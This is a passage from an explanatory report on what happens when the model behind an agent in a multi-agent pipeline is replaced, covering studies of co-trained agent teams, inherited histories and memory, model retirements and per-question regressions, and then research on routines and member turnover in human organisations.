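Developers can also train language-model agents as a team, which gives the agents more opportunity to adapt to one another. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members take turns adding to a shared text. Training one member changes the text that the others read. If the developer trains the agents one after another on transcripts recorded at the start, those transcripts are one update out of date for the second agent and two updates out of date for the third. Over *n* agents, these lags add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 updates, so the total mismatch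 grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

TeamTR records new transcripts after every update and limits how much each agent can change at a time, so the mismatch grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents instead. Teams of eight agents trained this way solved 87.9 per cent of problems on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 58.7 per cent for teams trained on the old transcripts.

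The researchers then trained a team of three Qwen2.5 agents, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After twenty stages of training, they replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a newer model more than five times its size. Performance on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, immediately fell by 18 per cent, then gradually recovered as training continued.

In a second version, they trained the stronger agent to imitate the weaker one it was replacing before letting it join the team. They used 500 samples of the existing team's text and stopped when the two agents' word-by-word probabilities were close. The whole team then improved in small steps. Preparing the new agent this way largely removed the drop, and the team ended up performing much better than after a direct swap. It also did better than a team that restarted training from scratch with the same remaining budget.

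The experiment doesn't show how much of the 18 per cent came from co-adaptation, because the agent that left had been through twenty stages of training on these tasks and its replacement had been through none. Swapping in an equally trained 1.5-billion-parameter agent from another team would separate the effect of unfamiliar habits from that of lack of practice. The theory covers only the updates after the swap, so it provides no guarantee for the preparation step.

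### When agents don't exchange text

Some experimental systems pass a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading and writing, to another model instead of words. This saves the time needed to write and read a message, but it requires an interface trained to convert one model's numbers into something another model can use.

In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sender but kept the receiver and the interface. The receiver's only inputs were a fixed instruction and the sender's representations, so it depended completely on those representations. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems and on choosing the next action in ALFWorld, a simulated household.

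| Task | Receiver | Original sender | No communication | Replaced sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.0% | 0.5% | 0.67% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 5.0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.6% | 0.25% | 0% |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.2-1B | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the sender removed at least 90 per cent of the benefit of communication on mathematics and all of it on ALFWorld. This could happen even if the new sender was no worse a model than the old one, because the interface couldn't interpret the numbers the new sender produced.

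LatBridge puts a third, unchanging model between sender and receiver, with one interface on each side. A developer who replaces the sender or receiver has to train only the interface next to the new model. Connecting ten different models through the middle model takes twenty interfaces, compared with ninety to connect every ordered pair directly. With matching interfaces, average accuracy over eight combinations of small models was 14.8 per cent on mathematics and 27.3 per cent on ALFWorld.

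Those averages are low, and they don't show how much information passes from sender to receiver, because the middle model also receives the task. The evidence that the repair worked is much weaker than the evidence that the old interface failed. A faster mode scored higher, at 18.0 and 36.6 per cent, but it bypasses the sender and builds the receiver's input directly from the task, so its scores were the same whichever model was the sender.

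### Continuing from a predecessor's work

Any language model can read another's text, so replacing an agent in an ordinary pipeline rarely stops communication completely. But the new agent can also pick up the old one's habits from that text. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks where later tasks depended on earlier ones. Partway through, they switched models and let the new one continue from the old one's full history.

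Strong models generally did worse with a weak model's history than with their own, and weak models did better with a strong model's. The pattern held, with smaller effects, when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks, so weak models' additional mistakes probably don't fully explain it. The size of the change also closely followed the difference in ability between the two models (*r* = 0.91 in these matched runs).

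The new model also copied its predecessor's methods. To measure this, Choi and colleagues compared features such as the length of search queries, using

shift = (*v*(new model, inherited history) − *v*(new model, own history)) / (*v*(old model) − *v*(new model, own history))

Here *v* is the average value of the feature. Suppose the old model's queries average 4 words and the new model's normally average 10. If the new model averages 5.5 words after inheriting the old model's history, the shift is (5.5 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 0.75, or three-quarters of the way to the old model's average. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions the budget and verifies its choices more often than Qwen3.5-4B. With the smaller model's history, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model. This is consistent with copied habits causing the loss, but the histories also differed in other ways.

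Replacing the history with a summary reduced the copying, but whether it improved results depended on which model came first.

| Change of model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

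The figures are average success on the remaining tasks. A strong model benefited from a summary that left out the weak model's methods, but still did worse than with its own history. A weak model did much better with a strong model's full history. When models changed several times, summarising only the weaker model's work worked better than passing on the full history in all sixteen comparisons.

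#### Worse than what?

These losses are relative to what the new model would have achieved doing all the work itself. A company deciding on an upgrade also needs to know whether switching to the new model works better than keeping the old one. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) allows both comparisons. On the SWE-bench Verified software repair tasks in which a switch took place, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7 per cent and the stronger Opus 4.7 alone solved 79.2 per cent. When Opus took over from Haiku partway through with the full transcript, the pair solved 69.2 per cent, an improvement over Haiku of less than half the difference between the two models.

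Continuing from Haiku's work also cost more, at $1.61 per task. Discarding that work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90, including the cost of the discarded work, and solved more tasks. Keeping Haiku's edited files but deleting its transcript raised success to 72.4 per cent. Deleting the transcript helped much more with the GPT-5.6 models Luna and Sol, raising success from 67.5 to 79.7 per cent, though Sol alone solved 83.7 per cent. The stronger models could use the code that the weaker models had changed, but the transcripts did more harm than good.

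### What survives in memory

An agent's long-term memory often outlasts the model that wrote it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) separates the model that writes a memory from the model that reads it. The study uses 48 invented histories, each with 160 questions whose answers are random codes, so no model could know them from training. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, store the histories either as free-form notes or as records in a fixed format of subject, relation and value.

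| Memory | Reader | Reads its own | Reads the other model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Suppose a company upgrades an agent from Llama to Qwen but keeps the notes Llama wrote. Qwen is the better model here, both with its own notes and with the complete history, but the agent's accuracy falls from 37.6 to 33.9 per cent. A company that switched from Qwen to Llama would see almost no change (47.2 to 47.5 per cent), because the weaker model would be using Qwen's better notes. Averaging Llama's gain from using Qwen's notes with Qwen's loss from using Llama's gives a figure close to zero, which hides both effects.

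The fixed records transferred almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray had designed the format around exactly the kinds of fact the questions covered. A real agent's memory is unlikely to fit a fixed format so well.

#### Writing, retrieving and reading

To find where information disappeared, Goyal and Ray asked each question under three conditions. The agent used its memory normally, or received the exact stored items that should hold the answer, or received the original event. If *a* is accuracy, then

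- retrieval loss = *a*(right stored items) − *a*(normal use)
- writing loss = *a*(original event) − *a*(right stored items)
- reading loss = 1 − *a*(original event)

The reading loss also includes anything else that stops an agent from answering, such as a hard question. Besides notes, Goyal and Ray tested a system that stores pieces of the original text and searches for the most relevant ones. The table gives each loss in percentage points.

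| Memory | Writing | Retrieval | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | 46.7 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 58.4 |
| Searchable original text | 0.5 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 45.0 |

These are losses relative to a perfect score, and most of them exist even when nobody changes the model, but they help locate faults. Agents working from notes failed mainly because the writer had left out facts. In a calibration test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the necessary evidence, while Llama's kept 64.5 per cent. But missing facts can't explain why Qwen did worse than Llama when both read the same notes by Llama. Having Qwen rewrite those notes in its own style didn't help.

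The searchable memory depends on a third model, the embedder, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that a search can compare. Upgrading to a newer embedder raised accuracy from 42.6 to 54.5 per cent when Goyal and Ray converted the whole store, but only to 47.5 per cent when they converted half of it. The half-converted system lost more than half of the possible gain, yet it ran without an error message because the two embedders' lists were the same length.

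Lost facts are hard to restore. Rewriting old notes without the original history never brought a new reader back to 90 per cent of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen managed this for 34 of the 48 histories, but Llama managed it for none because it kept reaching its output limit before finishing.

### When should a replacement be harmless?

Replacing the extractor does not make the system worse as long as the new one does not put correct results into a form that the next agent mishandles, and *e*(1 − *c*) does not rise. In a pipeline whose agents send signals, learn together or keep records, the neighbouring agents must also still be able to interpret what the new part produces and what the old part left behind.

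| What has to carry over | When it did | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The form of failures | Extractor leaves blanks: 99.5% (invented) | Extractor writes plausible numbers: 96% (invented) |
| The meaning of signals | Separately trained drivers do as well together as with copies | Gemini and GPT-5.2 read the lamp in opposite ways |
| The behaviour that a trained team expects | Prepared newcomer: little or no drop | Direct swap: down 18% |
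| The meaning of stored records | Fixed records: within 0.2 points | Llama's notes: Qwen loses 13.3 points |

The conditions come partly from these same results, so their agreement with the table isn't an independent test. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using all 72 ordered pairs of nine models. One model held a conversation up to the last turn, and a second model gave the final answer. If text is a good common interface, most switches should do little harm.

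Switching models partway through a conversation usually made no statistically significant difference compared with having the second model conduct the whole conversation. Of the 72 switches tested, 16 made a significant difference when the task was to answer questions about a passage, and 18 did when it was to follow accumulating instructions. Some of these differences were improvements. The largest significant loss was about 8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano on the instruction task. With only 200 conversations per pair, the tests could miss effects of a few points.

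Keeping to one developer's models seemed to help with questions about a passage, where switching among three GPT-5 models had almost no effect. On the instruction task, though, GPT-5 nano did 10.6 points better when GPT-5.2 had handled the earlier turns, so belonging to the same family doesn't make models interchangeable.

Before a swap, an operator can check a fixed record format more easily than an unwritten convention. The bank's documents might require only that the extractor output a number or a blank, and both extractors comply. But the checker works well only because the old extractor left a blank whenever it failed, and that isn't in the documents.

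## What breaks when the model in a working system is replaced?

The bank may have to replace the model behind its extractor even if that model works well. A commercial language model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider decides when to shut it down. Once it is shut down, every request to it fails, whereas programmers can usually keep using an old software library after its makers stop supporting it. If the bank's researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents all use the same model, retiring that model forces a change in all four.

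*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026; not the Kim of Kim and colleagues) compares how much notice providers give before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for models on general release, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and it retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026. Google publishes the earliest date it might shut a model down and may set the actual date later.

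A model can also change without the developer changing the name they call. Developers can call either a dated version or a general name, and the provider can point the general name to a newer model. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, one participant says a model update can make a whole system better or worse even when the team has changed nothing. Another keeps switching by choice, because an updated model may outperform the small model that suited a task best a few days earlier. Developers also switch because of price, and 13 per cent of the model changes that Kim collected mention cost.

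### What happens on the shutdown date

Kim searched GitHub, where developers store and share code, for commits (recorded code changes) that named a retired model and used words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits, of which 5,139 matched an official retirement. The results on timing use the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down.

Two researchers then labelled a sample of 300 matched commits without seeing each other's labels or the program's. They agreed closely on five of the six things they recorded (kappa between 0.89 and 0.95). They judged that only 62 per cent of the commits actually moved away from a retired model. Many of the others just updated a list of models or some documentation. Kim used the human labels to correct the totals.

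After this correction, an estimated 82 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown date. According to Kim's summary, these applications had already started failing, but the labels don't support that for all of them. Of the genuine migrations after shutdown, the researchers classed 40 per cent as repairs to a running product, 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 per cent as tidying up. Some of the programs may not have been in use.

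The table shows how often the researchers found breakage in genuine migrations.

| Provider of the retired model | Before shutdown | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42% | 63% |
| Google | 33% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 4% | 19% |

Each figure comes from fewer than fifty commits, and Google's first from only about a dozen, so the differences between them are approximate. Kim links the differences to notice periods, and in Kim's regression doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60 to 65 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, were late. But leaving that service meant rewriting code, which may also have encouraged planning. And 97 per cent of migrations from GPT-4 Vision Preview were late despite 183 days' notice.

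Programs that already sent their requests through a layer designed to make models interchangeable still made 70 per cent of their migrations after shutdown, about the same share as other programs. The 85 projects that went through more than one retirement did not improve with experience, with 73 per cent of their migrations coming after shutdown both the first time and afterwards.

### Four ways to break

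Kim describes four recurring kinds of breakage.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard failure | The request returns an error and the feature stops | A program completed its discovery step, but every outreach message it then tried to draft failed |
| Silent failure | The program catches the error and supplies something else as the result | A tool for identifying breeds always answered "Golden Retriever" |
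| Incompatible settings | The new model rejects a setting that the old one accepted | A replacement refuses the old setting for maximum output length, so changing the model's name doesn't restore the service |
| Pinned version | The code asks for one dated version, chosen to keep results reproducible, and the provider retires it | A program still calls the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

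The researchers found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or about 8 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because people don't write repairs for failures they haven't noticed. According to one commit, a program's AI analysis had been failing silently for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A hard failure in the bank's extractor would stop the pipeline, and someone would investigate. With a silent failure, such as the upgraded extractor writing plausible wrong numbers, the pipeline would keep running. A wrong answer of "Golden Retriever" would likewise pass a format check, because it is a valid breed in a valid format, and the next agent would work from it.

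### The same average, different mistakes

When a model is retired and developers have to replace it, few seem to measure the effect. Only 4.5 per cent of the matched commit messages mention an evaluation or a regression suite, a set of tests that check whether things that used to work still do. Developers who do test often compare average scores, which can hide large differences in individual results.

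Suppose the bank runs two models many times on each of ten company filings. The invented figures below are the percentage of attempts in which each model extracts the right revenue.

| Filing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| New model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

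The average accuracy hasn't changed, but the model's accuracy on six of the ten filings has. This matters if the bank has built its process around the old model's weaknesses. Say filings 8 to 10 are scanned documents, and the bank sends all scans to an employee who always gets them right. Switching to the new model lowers the accuracy of the whole process from 94 to 70 per cent, because the employee is now checking the filings that the model handles best.

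Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for such reversals across OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model each of 900 questions 50 times, changing only the model name in the requests. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. When they randomly shuffled the answers between models a thousand times, questions almost never met both criteria.

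| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
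| 5.5 to Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Olympiad mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine pairings of upgrade and benchmark show both reliable gains and reliable losses. These pairings aren't independent, since they involve only three models from one company. Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks that these models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and rejected several well-known ones as too easy. Results on an ordinary workload might therefore change less.

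Asking each question only once would have measured the losses poorly. The nine pairings had 202 reliable losses in total, but when Xu and Wu picked one answer per model at random, only 87 of these showed up as a change from right to wrong. Another 88 questions went from right to wrong in that comparison but were not reliable losses.

#### A drop that depends on the reader

The 3.9-point fall in instruction following from GPT-5.5 to Sol appears under strict scoring. Under the benchmark's loose scoring, which ignores certain differences in surface format, the fall was 0.04 points.

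Out of 15,000 answers, Sol had 585 fewer successes than GPT-5.5. It gave 581 more answers with format failures but only six more wrong ones. The full loss would affect a program that expects an exact format, while a person or another language model might hardly notice it. So the same upgrade could be harmless at some handoffs in a pipeline and damaging at others, depending on what receives the output.

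### A newer model in an older agent

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) provides some of the best-known evidence on replacing a model inside an agent. The benchmark suite has more than 2,400 problems from scientific research, such as finding papers, analysing data and rerunning experiments. The paper tests many agents with several models each, including the then-new GPT-5.

The generic agent, called ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. Replacing OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 raised the agent's average score across eleven benchmarks from 39.4 to 44.0 per cent, but its score rose on only seven of them and fell on the other four. It rose from 16.3 to 41.1 per cent on a benchmark that asks agents to set up and run machine-learning experiments. It fell from 56.8 to 45.9 per cent on one about reproducing published results, though that benchmark has only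 37 problems, so the fall could be chance.

Bragg and colleagues were more surprised that most of the agents they had built for particular tasks did worse with GPT-5. The table compares GPT-5 with the best earlier model tried in each agent and gives 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Specialised agent | Task | Best earlier model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA | Long answers to scientific questions | 87.7 ± 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 85.9 ± 1.6 |
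| DataVoyager | Finding and testing hypotheses in data | 31.1 ± 5.0 (o3) | 29.6 ± 4.9 |
| Asta Code | Running experiments from published code | 16.3 ± 9.4 (GPT-4.1) | 13.5 ± 9.4 |
| Table Synthesis | Tables that compare papers | 41.6 ± 3.5 (o3) | 42.6 ± 3.5 |

The losses are small and the intervals overlap in every row. The comparison also slightly favours the earlier models, because the best of their several scores probably owes something to luck. GPT-5 beat at least one earlier model in each of these agents. The results suggest that the newer model brought these agents little or no benefit, but not that it harmed them. GPT-5 could still be a bad purchase, since Scholar QA cost almost nine times as much per question with it as with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

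Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for loops like ReAct, which would make it less adaptable to other ways of working. They didn't test this explanation.

#### Have later models changed the picture?

Later results don't settle the matter, because they mostly concern simple agents. In April 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which runs the benchmark, tested six newer models, all in the simple ReAct loop. According to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent for Asta v0, Ai2's own system, which used older models and routed each task to a specialised agent. Ai2 reported no results for specialised agents with the new models, so those agents might have improved too.

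Software repair offers clearer evidence that a newer model can do very well in an unchanged harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one coding agent scored 49.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4. A second agent's score rose from 52.8 to 76.8 per cent across a similar span of models.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that elaborate harnesses generally add less as models improve. On the same benchmark, two such harnesses beat a minimal one by 9.6 and 13.6 points with weaker models and by less with stronger ones, though the advantage didn't shrink steadily in every model family. Old scaffolding may therefore become unnecessary, which is different from a new model making the agent worse. A third participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* goes further, saying that "today's design pattern may be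 tomorrow's anti-pattern."

A specialised harness doesn't have to be tied to one model, either. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) cite the AstaBench result as a warning and test their own literature assistant with three models from two developers. Each model did better with the harness than without it, and in the main test the score rose from 38.7 to 87.4 per cent of questions. But they only compared each model with and without the harness, so the results don't show whether a later model will do better in it than an earlier one.

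### From one model to a chain of agents

Most of this evidence comes from programs that call a single model. In Kim's data, 78 per cent of the migrating applications only sent prompts, while 13 per cent showed signs of tool or agent calls. The median number of added lines of code was 63 in the second group and 6 in the first, which measures the effort of repair but not how often chains break.

Hard failures carry over directly to the pipeline, because an agent whose model no longer exists can't do its part. The effect of reliable losses on particular questions is harder to predict. If the bank upgrades the model behind all four agents, the damage depends, as with other errors in a chain, on whether the agents get worse at the same jobs or at different ones. Some of the affected reports will also pass through an agent that has improved, and a checker with access to the filings may catch the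 new mistakes. Converting Xu and Wu's percentages into a failure rate for a pipeline would require knowing all of this.

A stronger model may also fail to help because of another component. *CAFE* (2026), which proposes a way to test multi-component systems, notes that a stronger model may improve answers only when the search step has found good material. If the bank's researcher brings back the wrong filing, a better analyst will still be working from it.

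The clearest direct evidence on a team is the 18 per cent drop in the TeamTR experiment after Xie and colleagues replaced one agent with a larger model. But this was a single swap among small models that had trained together, and most companies build their pipelines from models that have not. Khraishi and colleagues tested conversations in which one model replaced another, which is closer to ordinary use, and most of those switches made no detectable difference. Only one model changed in both experiments, whereas retiring a model can change every agent at once.

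Zhu and colleagues replaced senders and receivers in the LatBridge experiments. They had to build their own comparisons because no existing method was a suitable baseline for replacing an agent's model. Choi and colleagues also studied replacement directly, but in a single agent that inherits its predecessor's history.

AstaBench is a small real example of a system with two connected parts, an agent that does the work and a model that grades it. Providers retired two of the grading models, and Ai2 replaced them with newer versions from the same families, as the providers recommended. One replacement gave scores comparable to the old ones. The other, which grades complete research projects, was notably stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code, so Ai2 had to regrade the earlier agents' work to keep the comparison fair. If the bank's reviewer changed in the same way, it would reject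 more work even though the writer had not changed, and the bank might well try to repair the writer first.

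## What does research on routines in human organisations explain?

Much of the research on how organisations replace people without stopping work concerns routines. A routine is a repeated pattern of interdependent actions by several people, in which each action prompts the next. For example, when a company applies for a loan at a bank staffed by people, a clerk opens a file, which prompts an analyst to ask for the company's accounts. When the accounts arrive, a manager sets a date for the decision.

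This looks a lot like a pipeline, and several papers from 2026 apply ideas about organisations to groups of AI agents. How far those ideas apply to agents depends mainly on where a routine is stored and what happens to it when somebody leaves.

### Memory, habit and pattern

The economists Nelson and Winter gave an influential account of routines in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). According to *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes, because a firm's routines help determine whether it survives, and also to a memory and a truce.

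Organisations store knowledge in their routines, the things they regularly do. They "remember by doing", in Nelson and Winter's phrase. A bank may retain the ability to lend to farmers because its employees do it every spring, even if none of them could write the method down.

Routines act as a truce between members of an organisation who want different things. In a bank, for example, sales staff want loans approved and risk staff want to avoid losses. A settled procedure stops them from arguing over who decides each application, but it doesn't establish which side is right. Replacing it with a more efficient procedure can therefore restart the argument.

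In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) describe routines as "reciprocally-triggered sequences of actions" and argue that each member holds only a part, in procedural memory. This memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle, is fairly automatic and hard to put into words. It makes routines fast and reliable, but it also means that people sometimes carry a routine automatically into a situation it doesn't suit.

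Feldman and Pentland (2003) distinguished two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the pattern people refer to, such as "hiring", and the performative aspect is what particular people do at particular times and places. People use the pattern to guide and explain their actions, and the pattern exists only because they keep acting it out, sometimes with small changes.

A written procedure is neither of the two. Feldman and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Suchman of an office that filed documents in triplicate. The procedure had seven clearly defined steps, but real cases were messier, and staff had to use judgement to make it look, at the end, as if they had followed all seven. A new employee who learned only the seven steps could not have done the job.

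### Do routines make organisations rigid?

For a long time, most researchers treated routines as a source of stability. March and Simon had described them in 1958 as fixed responses that people give to a defined stimulus without looking for alternatives. On this view, routines change mainly when something forces them to, such as a financial crisis or a new technology.

In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) set out to study what keeps routines stable. She spent about 1,750 hours over four years with the student housing department of a large American state university. She followed five annual routines she expected to be among the least likely to change (budgeting, hiring, training, moving students in and closing the halls), but found that most were changing substantially.

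At first, applicants for jobs in the residence halls applied and interviewed at each hall separately, and might receive several offers. Later, they submitted one central application, interviewed at the halls that interested them, and received a single offer. Feldman traces such changes to how participants reacted to the previous round. They repaired what had gone wrong, pursued possibilities that the round had opened, or tried to get closer to an ideal they had fallen short of.

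Part of the dispute is about whether to describe a routine by its steps or by how people carry them out. The hiring routine kept the same steps of applying, screening, interviewing and offering, so it looks stable to someone who considers only those, but the staff changed how they carried them out. Feldman's evidence also comes from one department whose staff had some discretion, so it shows that routines can change from within but not how often they do. The best evidence for rigidity comes from laboratory games with fixed rules and a fixed goal that last less than an hour, and people who keep to a habit for that long may well revise it over a year.

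### A card game without talking

Cohen and Bacdayan invented one of these games, Target the Two, to watch routines form. It uses six cards, the two, three and four of both hearts and clubs. Two players hold one card each. The other four lie on the board, two face up in the positions called Target and Up, and two face down. The players win by getting the two of hearts into Target.

On each turn, a player swaps the card in hand for one on the board, or passes. The Colorkeeper, who moves first, may swap with Target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the Numberkeeper only if they have the same number. Each player sees the two face-up cards and their own, and the players can't talk. They share a payment that shrinks with every move, so both want to finish quickly.

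Suppose the four of clubs is in Target and the two of hearts is in Up. The Colorkeeper holds the two of clubs and the Numberkeeper holds the four of hearts. There are two ways to win.

| Turn | Through the four of hearts | Through the two of clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Colorkeeper | Takes the two of hearts from Up | Puts the two of clubs in Target |
| Numberkeeper | Puts the four of hearts in Target | Takes the two of hearts from Up |
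| Colorkeeper | Puts the two of hearts in Target and wins | Passes |
| Numberkeeper | | Puts the two of hearts in Target and wins |

In each route, one player supplies the intermediate card and the other finishes, and the players swap roles in the other route. Nobody assigns these roles, so the players have to infer them from the visible cards and each other's moves.

Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who played 40 hands each. There were too many different deals for anyone to memorise whole sequences of moves, so players learned a few simple if-then rules instead. For example, a player would take the intermediate card whenever it was face up, and a Colorkeeper who already held the two of hearts would pass and wait for the partner. Each player's own rules combined with the partner's to produce a joint pattern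 that neither had planned.

#### Learning on the wrong deals

Which route is shorter depends on the deal. Of the 120 starting layouts with a black three or four in Target, each route is shorter in 54, and they are equally short in the other 12. Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, used this to test whether early experience would trap people in one route. They split 60 pairs into two groups, one training on hands that favoured the two of clubs and the other on hands that favoured the red intermediate card. Both groups then played the same 27 random hands.

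The two groups kept playing differently. When the two of hearts was in Up and the Colorkeeper held the two of clubs, almost all the pairs in one group used the clubs route and most in the other used the red route. The researchers sorted 58 of the pairs into five types by their moves in the last 27 hands.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Hands played by the clubs route | Moves per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
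| Kept to the clubs route | 12 | 92% | 6.1 |
| Kept to the red route | 15 | 14% | 6.0 |
| Used both and switched roles together | 11 | 42% | 6.2 |
| One partner tried both, the other kept to one | 8 | 24% | 6.1 |
| Offered the partner's card before seeking their own | 12 | 60% | 6.6 |

Every pair that kept to one route had trained on hands that favoured it. These pairs used that route even on hands where the other was shorter, which is what Cohen and Bacdayan meant by carrying a routine into an unsuitable situation.

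Yet the table also shows that pairs that kept to one route did about as well on average as pairs that switched, needing 6.0 or 6.1 moves per hand compared with 6.2. Egidi and Narduzzo explain this by saying that flexible partners have to interpret each other's moves. If the Colorkeeper takes the card in Up, the Numberkeeper may think that the Colorkeeper wanted it, or that the card left in its place is an offer. Pairs that always used the same route had no such doubt, and avoiding misunderstandings apparently made up for what they lost on unsuitable hands.

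This balance depends on the random deals, which favoured each route about equally often. If nearly all the later hands had suited the other route, the same habit would presumably have hurt performance badly. A routine's value therefore depends on the cases it is used for as well as on the people who follow it.

### When one member is replaced

The card players kept their partners throughout. Other experiments replaced a group member, and many of them measure how this disrupts transactive memory, the group's shared knowledge of which member knows or does what. This knowledge lets people specialise, because each can rely on the others for the rest. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a 1995 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which groups that had trained together to assemble electronics did better than groups whose members had trained separately.

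*Group cognition, membership change, and performance* (Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues, 2007) compared laboratory groups that kept all their members with groups that replaced one or all of them. Groups with one newcomer did worse than both the intact groups and the entirely new ones. The remaining members kept the division of work they had developed with their old colleague and expected the newcomer to fit into it, whatever the newcomer was good at. In a second study, the researchers told the remaining members to think, before starting the task, about what the group knew, and this avoided the inefficiency of relying on the old division of work.

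Shared knowledge of who does what can become a handicap once it is out of date. When one member of a group is new, the group may assume it already knows who can do what, whereas a group of strangers would have to ask.

#### Who can talk to whom

The harm also depends on how a group communicates. In *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) had 109 groups of four build a small program that collected and sorted news. Each member received specialised information about a different part of the software, and members could communicate only by instant message. In some groups everyone could message everyone else, while in others three members could message only a fourth, central member.

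After a 30-minute practice, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some of the groups. The newcomer had the same training and special information as the person who left, but had not practised with anyone. The groups then built the program and suggested improvements to it. The table compares groups that had a replacement with groups of the same kind that didn't. All groups together averaged 2.0 errors and 4.4 useful new features.

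| Network | Errors | New features | Transactive memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 0.7 more | 1.3 fewer | 52.4, compared with 55.1 |
| Everyone linked only to a central member | 1.6 fewer | 1.4 more | 52.9, compared with 50.9 |

Stable groups developed a better shared understanding of their members when everyone could talk to each other, but that understanding depended on those particular people. Centralised groups had a simpler structure that a newcomer could see at once, and they sent the newcomer more messages. Argote and colleagues also chose tasks that reward fresh ideas, which may be why a replacement helped the centralised groups rather than just harming them less.

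The difference between the two networks is statistically significant for both errors and features. The damage to fully connected groups, taken alone, is much less certain, because the estimate of 0.7 extra errors is smaller than its standard error (0.86). The participants had also known one another for just half an hour, so the experiment can't show what happens to a team with years of shared habits.

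#### Surgeons at two hospitals

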